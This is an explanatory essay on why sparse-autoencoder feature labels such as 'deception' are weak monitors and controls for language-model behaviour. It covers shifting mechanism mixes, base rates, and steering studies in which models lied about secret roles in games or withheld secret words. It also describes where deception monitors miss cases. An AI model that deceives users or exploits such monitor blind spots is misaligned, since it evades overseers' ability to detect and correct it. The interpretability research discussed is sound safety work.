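| Describe | What activates this feature? | Examples of weak as well as strong activation |
| Detect | Is the behavior occurring? | Misses and false alarms for each subtype of the behavior |
| Control | Can changing the feature start or stop the behavior? | Interventions in several situations |
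| Explain | Why did the model behave this way? | The feature's causes and its effects on later components |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends three checks on an SAE feature. Ablating the feature should remove its labeled concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the matching behavior (sufficiency), and its effects should be limited to that concept (specificity). A feature that belongs to only one of several mechanisms for a behavior can fail the first check even if its label is accurate.

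### Describing what activates a feature

A language model usually labels an SAE latent with a short description of the passages that activate the latent most strongly. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, according to *DECODE* (2026), so people can't check every description by hand. They use automatic scores instead, but different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same description. Some latents also respond to passages with no coherent pattern, so no short description would be accurate.

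Even a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) reviews two studies that support this. Korznikov and colleagues found that baselines made from random features could do about as well as trained SAEs on tests of interpretability, probing and editing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

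One label can be enough to describe one feature, if people read it as describing the feature and not a behavior. A latent that responds to spy novels could reasonably get the label "deception", but a model can write about a spy honestly, and it can mislead a user without mentioning deception. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how models use tools, treats its labels as brief aids for the reader, not as definitive names for circuits.

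### Detecting a behavior when the mix of mechanisms changes

Suppose that a model deceives its users through three mechanisms, and that engineers monitor one feature. The feature responds to nearly every case produced by mechanism A, half of those produced by B, and hardly any produced by C. These are invented numbers for 100 cases of deception:

| Mechanism | Share of its cases detected | Cases at first | Detected | Cases later | Detected |
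|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60 | 57 | 10 | 9.5 |
| B | 50% | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | | 100 | 72.5 | 100 | 27.5 |

The detection rate falls from 72.5% to 27.5%, although neither the feature nor any of the mechanisms has changed. If mechanism $i$ produces a share $p_i$ of the cases and the feature detects a share $d_i$ of those, the overall rate is

$$\sum_i p_i d_i.$$

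A published detection rate therefore holds only for a particular mix of mechanisms. The mix could shift if users make different requests or the model is trained further.

Acting on the monitor's alarms can also shift the mix of mechanisms. Suppose engineers find a way to prevent every case the monitor detected in the first group. Of the 27.5 cases that remain, 3 come from A, 15 from B and 9.5 from C. If new cases arise in those proportions, the monitor will detect only 39% of them. Engineers who looked only at the number of alarms would see a large improvement and might not notice that the monitor now detects a much smaller share of cases.

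Test data can also make a detector look better than it is. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests individual SAE features as monitors for IOI, the grammar task from earlier sections. Each feature was supposed to signal that the model was about to predict a particular name as the indirect object. The test set for each name had 50 prompts in which it was the indirect object and 200 in which it did not appear. A feature that responded only to the presence of the name would do equally well, so prompts in which the same name was the subject would have been a harder test. The paper calls the result a best case.

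### The case for one label

One feature could detect every mechanism if they all led to the same late stage of processing. Suppose the model must activate a common signal just before it deceives someone, whichever mechanism started the process, and a feature for this signal detects 90% of cases from each mechanism. The overall detection rate is then 90% for any mix of A, B and C. Blocking the signal might also prevent the deception, even if no one has found the mechanisms that lead to the signal.

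Refusal is the most promising candidate for a behavior that a single labeled feature could stand for, since the mechanisms behind safety refusals seem to share some late stages. Refusals also often have a recognizable form, so different mechanisms have to produce similar words. The mechanisms behind sycophancy and deception may also share stages, but the evidence is less consistent.

When several mechanisms converge on one late feature, that feature helps much more with detecting and controlling the behavior than with explaining it. It can show that a refusal is coming, but not whether the model judged the request harmful or lacked information. These causes need different remedies. A wrongly refused medical question may call for changes to safety training, while a refused question about an obscure person may call for better access to facts.

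A late feature might also respond to a common form of words instead of the behavior. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives an example from a dataset in which models lie about what they know. In 125 of one Llama model's 139 lies, the model denied knowing an answer that it had been shown to know. Checking only whether each reply denied knowledge, without using activations, separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. A feature for "I don't know" would therefore look like a good lie detector on this dataset. But it would raise false alarms when the model really did not know, and miss lies that took another form.

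Deceptive replies have no fixed form, so similar wording can't make the mechanisms behind them converge. Those mechanisms might still share a stage, such as forming a representation of what the listener should believe.

Using sparse features instead of raw activations does not remove these problems. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two at one layer of Gemma 2 27B by training probes on several categories of lie. SAE features generally did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse. The main exception was a setting involving pressure to cause harm, where SAE features improved some probes' scores. These probes could combine many latents, so a single labeled latent would have had even less information.

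### Why a good detector may be a poor control

A feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately in Gemma 2 models. They projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens most closely associated with it. A feature's input score was the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appeared in this list. Its output score measured how much the probability of the listed tokens rose when they strengthened the feature.

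Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. One latent in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", but strengthening it either did nothing useful or made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a latent in layer 22 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, although the text that activated this latent did not match its associated tokens.

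When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores, steering worked two to three times as well on a standard benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that correlation with a behavior is not the best criterion for choosing latents to change it.

An SAE latent can fail to detect a feature even when its direction can be used to control that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained small artificial networks to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. Some features ended up in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$. An SAE latent along $d$ has a cosine similarity of 1 with the first feature and −1 with the second. A common scoring method ignores the sign, so it counts the latent as a match for both. But a latent's activation cannot be negative, so it stays at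 zero when only the second feature is present, and monitoring it would miss that feature. An engineer could still increase the second feature by subtracting the latent's direction.

Bal found that in one poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents did not activate when their supposed feature was present. A well-trained SAE still had two such latents. These figures come from networks far simpler than a language model. In a small test on GPT-2, seven of 83 concepts had a close match, and one of those seven matches was inactive. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a method that always assigned the nearest latent would have given one latent many labels.

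Control is even harder when a behavior has several mechanisms. In the example with mechanisms A, B and C, disabling A would remove at most 60% of the original cases, and perhaps none if B or C took over. The effects of steering can also depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, as Ronge and colleagues found when they steered Llama 3.1 with SAE features (reviewed in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*).

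### Tests of features labeled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing labels could identify or prevent strategic lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received a transcript of a game that had reached the sixth round. The model was the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. It could tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. All 38 models lied at least once.

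The team then examined Gemma 2 with SAE latents that already had automatic labels. Latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. The only one that activated reliably was labeled "secrecy in interactions", which would fit the subject of the game even if the model were telling the truth.

They next steered Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game about snails and slugs. They tried more than 100 features related to deception, and none of them stopped the model from claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. One of these features was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and they set it to both its minimum and its maximum. They could prevent the model from mentioning bananas by steering a feature for bananas.

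These results are preliminary. Some models had as few as two trials, and the prompt told them to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the lies were moves in a game. If the researchers changed the features one at a time, backup mechanisms could have hidden the features' effects. The labels may also accurately describe text about deception, in which case the mistake was assuming that the same features produce deception.

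DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They compared SAE activations for 149 prompts about insider trading and found visible clusters for replies that made the trade and replies that refused. But telling trades from refusals is a different task from telling lies from true statements. Several of the most informative latents had labels about securities regulation and financial transactions.

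A latent with the "tactical deception" label did affect the model's answers in another study of Llama 3.3 70B, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. When they suppressed any of six latents related to deception or role-play, the model nearly always answered yes. When they strengthened the latents, it rarely did. They also steered groups of such latents on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them strengthened.

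So the labeled features do affect the model's behavior, but they don't affect every kind of deception. It isn't clear that their effects involve deception at all, because a model that repeats a misconception may simply be wrong, and nobody can check an answer about consciousness against a known truth. The steering strengths also differed. Berg and colleagues stayed within ±0.6, where they expected the features to be most stable, while DeLeeuw and colleagues used ±1.

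Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) chose features by their effects as well as their labels in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what an MLP does to its input rather than the activations. This let them trace how one feature contributes to another. In their prompts, they gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it that the word had to stay hidden, and asked for the word. They then traced features from terms such as "hidden" to the output and kept the 112 that could reverse the model's behavior when steered.

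They then steered the ten features that appeared most often. Suppressing all ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Suppressing just two of them, labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had the same effect, while suppressing other pairs from the ten succeeded in 45.8% of cases on average. Strengthening the ten worked much less well. It made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

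"Suppressing" understates this intervention, because the team subtracted five times a feature's activation, so a feature with activation $x$ ended at $-4x$ instead of zero. They also counted a reply as deceptive whenever it did not reveal the word, which would include a reply that openly said the word was confidential. The two central features may therefore control secrecy rather than lying.

| Study | Behavior | Result of suppressing the features |
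|---|---|---|
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Lying about a secret role in a game | The model still lied |
| Berg and colleagues | Claiming to be conscious; repeating misconceptions | More claims to be conscious; fewer misconceptions than with the features strengthened |
| Lim and colleagues | Withholding a secret word on instruction | The model always revealed the word |

Lim and colleagues succeeded on the narrowest of these behaviors, using features they had selected for it. Their result supports using labeled features for a specific task, but it gives little reason to expect that the same ten features would stop a model from lying about its role in a game.

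### Jade and the problem of projection

Philosophers have long asked whether a result about one mechanism applies to others with the same label. Jaegwon Kim discussed the question in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), using the example of jade. "Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical structures. Suppose a geologist tests thousands of pieces of jade and finds that they all have some property, but every piece happens to be jadeite. The tests give good evidence that jadeite has the property but little reason to expect it of nephrite, so they do not support a conclusion about jade in general.

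Kim argued that psychological categories have the same problem if very different physical structures realize them. A discovery about pain in humans would not automatically apply to pain in a creature with another kind of nervous system. He concluded that scientists should expect separate laws for each kind of structure, instead of one set of laws for pain.

A deception feature tested only on mechanism A detects 95% of those cases, but this result does not generalize to mechanism C, where the feature detects only 5%. Testing thousands more examples of A would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it would not help predict the detection rate for C.

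In *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997), Jerry Fodor replied to Kim that jade is a poor comparison because it is just two minerals under one name. A psychological state, he argued, has a functional role that many structures could fill, including undiscovered ones. Sciences other than physics find reliable generalizations about things that are very different physically. Fodor admitted he could not explain why the world contains such regularities, but he thought it clearly does.

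Clocks illustrate what each of them got right. If a clock runs fast, its owner will tend to arrive early, whether it uses a pendulum or a quartz crystal, because this effect depends only on the time the clock shows. But a pendulum clock runs slower on a mountain, where gravity is weaker, and a quartz clock does not. Someone who had tested only pendulum clocks would be wrong to conclude that altitude slows clocks in general.

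Fodor's reply therefore helps most with generalizations about a behavior's role, such as the effect of a lie on someone who believes it. Kim's warning applies more directly to a detector that reads activations, because the detector depends on how the model produces the lie, and that is where realizers are most likely to differ. The exception is when the mechanisms converge on a late stage, because they then share an internal property as well as an output. Whether two cases count as different realizers also depends on how finely we describe them.

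### Inferring a behavior from an active feature

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they infer what a person is doing mentally from activity in a brain region. Russell Poldrack analyzed this "reverse inference" in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). A region that is usually active during one task may also be active during many others. Using a database of imaging studies, he estimated that activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with language, would raise the probability that a task involved language from 50% to only 69%.

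The same calculation applies to a labeled feature. If $B$ is the behavior and $F$ is activation of the feature above a chosen threshold, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(B \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(F \mid B)\,P(B) + P(F \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)}.$$

If the detector that catches 72.5% of deceptive replies also raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 replies it will catch 72.5 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 999 honest ones. About 7% of its alarms will be correct, and fewer than 3% after the mix of mechanisms reverses. The alarms could still help select replies to examine more closely, but an active "deception" feature would be poor evidence that any particular reply was deceptive.

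A more specific feature would help, and a better category might too. Price and Friston proposed better categories for neuroscience in *Functional ontologies for cognition* (2005). They pointed out that researchers had given the same part of the left fusiform gyrus different names depending on the task they were studying, such as reading words or recognizing objects. They argued that a region's label should account for its activity across all of these tasks, and suggested "sensorimotor integration" as a broader label for this region.

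For language models, this would mean revising labels whenever a new test contradicts them. Researchers might relabel the Gemma 2 latents that stayed inactive during lies as "text about betrayal", and the two central features in Qwen3-4B as "keeping information confidential". They could also revise the behavioral categories. If false statements and omissions consistently had different mechanisms, monitoring them separately would make more sense than looking for one deception feature.

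A label broadened to something like "sensorimotor integration" can fit so many tasks that it no longer predicts which ones will activate the region. Price and Friston's proposal works only if the new label makes predictions that could be wrong.

### Three views of what a label can explain

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to one output. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes left by earlier jurors and add their own, and the jury must deliver a single verdict. No juror has followed the whole case, and other jurors could have done much of the same work.

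They distinguish two ways this happens. In compositional polyphony, several partial mechanisms have to combine. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was near 92 and another determined that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. In realizational polyphony, a model has several circuits that can each do the task, which is close to degeneracy in the strict sense.

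If a mechanism is compositional, a label on one feature explains only part of the behavior. If the behavior has several alternative mechanisms, the label may fully explain it in some cases and be irrelevant in others.

Even a successful explanation may involve more than one feature. When researchers described a pregnant patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for, it suggested visual disturbances. They traced this answer through a feature for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. When they inhibited the feature, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. This is good evidence that the label explains something about the answer. But Queloz and Beckmann point out that "the preeclampsia feature" is shorthand for several internal representations with slightly different content and roughly the same role.

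They also warn against what they call the localization fallacy. Researchers commit it when they find that a model does a task with a reliable circuit, later see the model do the task while that circuit is idle, and conclude that nothing reliable produced the new answer. Their conclusion depends on there being no other reliable circuit for the task. Someone who concludes that a model is honest because its deception feature is inactive similarly assumes that the model can't deceive without that feature.

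Their evidence is stronger for compositional polyphony than for realizational polyphony. For realizational polyphony, they rely on Chen and colleagues' low-overlap subgraphs in GPT-2, which may not be independent routes in the full model. Their definition of understanding does not depend on this result, since it requires only that the model have some reliable circuitry and apply it correctly, and that this circuitry control the output.

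Some AI safety researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from multiple realizability. They argue that if a network can produce the same behavior from many patterns of activation, and can compensate when part of it is disabled, then breaking it down into causal parts may never be enough to predict or control what it will do. This is a good objection to relying on one label, but a less convincing one to monitoring internals in general, because a particular trained model may not have every mechanism that could produce the behavior, and some of those it has may converge. The strength of this broader objection depends on how many routes a model actually uses, and whether new ones appear when training or users put pressure on the monitored one.

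On a pragmatic view, a label only has to help people predict and control behavior, even if it doesn't name a real unit of the model's computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is compatible with this view because it recommends treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. An advantage of the pragmatic view is that engineers can test a label without first settling what counts as a mechanism. For example, a "confidentiality" feature that reliably makes a model reveal a secret word is useful for getting the word, whatever else the feature does.

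But a label that has predicted behavior so far may fail when conditions change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a feature that reflects a correlation between gender and profession. Intervening on that feature may fail in a context where the correlation no longer holds, because the feature has a different function there or because other features matter more. In the example with three mechanisms, a pragmatist would have been satisfied with the label after the first 100 cases and then been surprised by the next 100. Someone who knew the mechanisms would have known which change in conditions to worry about.

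The pragmatic view is therefore enough for a monitor whose users can keep checking it against known outcomes. It is weaker for detecting deception, because users may never learn that the monitor missed a case, and weaker still for explaining why a model misled someone.

### What a label should report

Researchers rarely know all the mechanisms behind a behavior, so they have to test subtypes that might have different ones. For deception, these could include false statements on instruction, false statements with only an incentive, and omissions. Suppose that these correspond to mechanisms A, B and C in the earlier example. Instead of the single word "deception", the feature's label could then come with an entry like this one, again with invented numbers:

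| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and feature | Model version, layer, SAE version and latent number |
| What activates it | Plans to hide a fact; sometimes spy fiction |
| Deceptive replies detected | Instructed falsehoods 95%, falsehoods with an incentive 50%, omissions 5% |
| False alarms | Ordinary replies 1%, honest replies in games that reward lying 12% |
| Effect of suppressing it | Instructed falsehoods fall by 70%; no measurable effect on omissions |
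| Not tested | Conversations in other languages; tasks that use tools |

With separate detection rates, an engineer can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of cases, which isn't possible from a single average of 72.5%. The effect of suppressing the feature should also be reported separately, because a latent can be useful for control but useless for detection, as in Bal's artificial networks.

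A feature's false-alarm rate depends on which honest replies the researcher tests it on. *The Geometry of Lies* compares a threshold that flags 1% of replies to a standard set of general instructions with one that flags a fixed share of the honest answers in the dataset under test. A feature that responds to games or secrets might activate rarely on general instructions but often on honest replies in a game like Secret Agenda. An engineer who plans to monitor negotiations or role-play therefore needs the false-alarm rate on honest replies from those settings.

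The entry has to identify the exact model and SAE because another SAE trained on the same model may divide its activations differently. Further training can also change which mechanisms the model uses, so the detection rates need to be measured again after each update, even if the feature still responds to the same passages.
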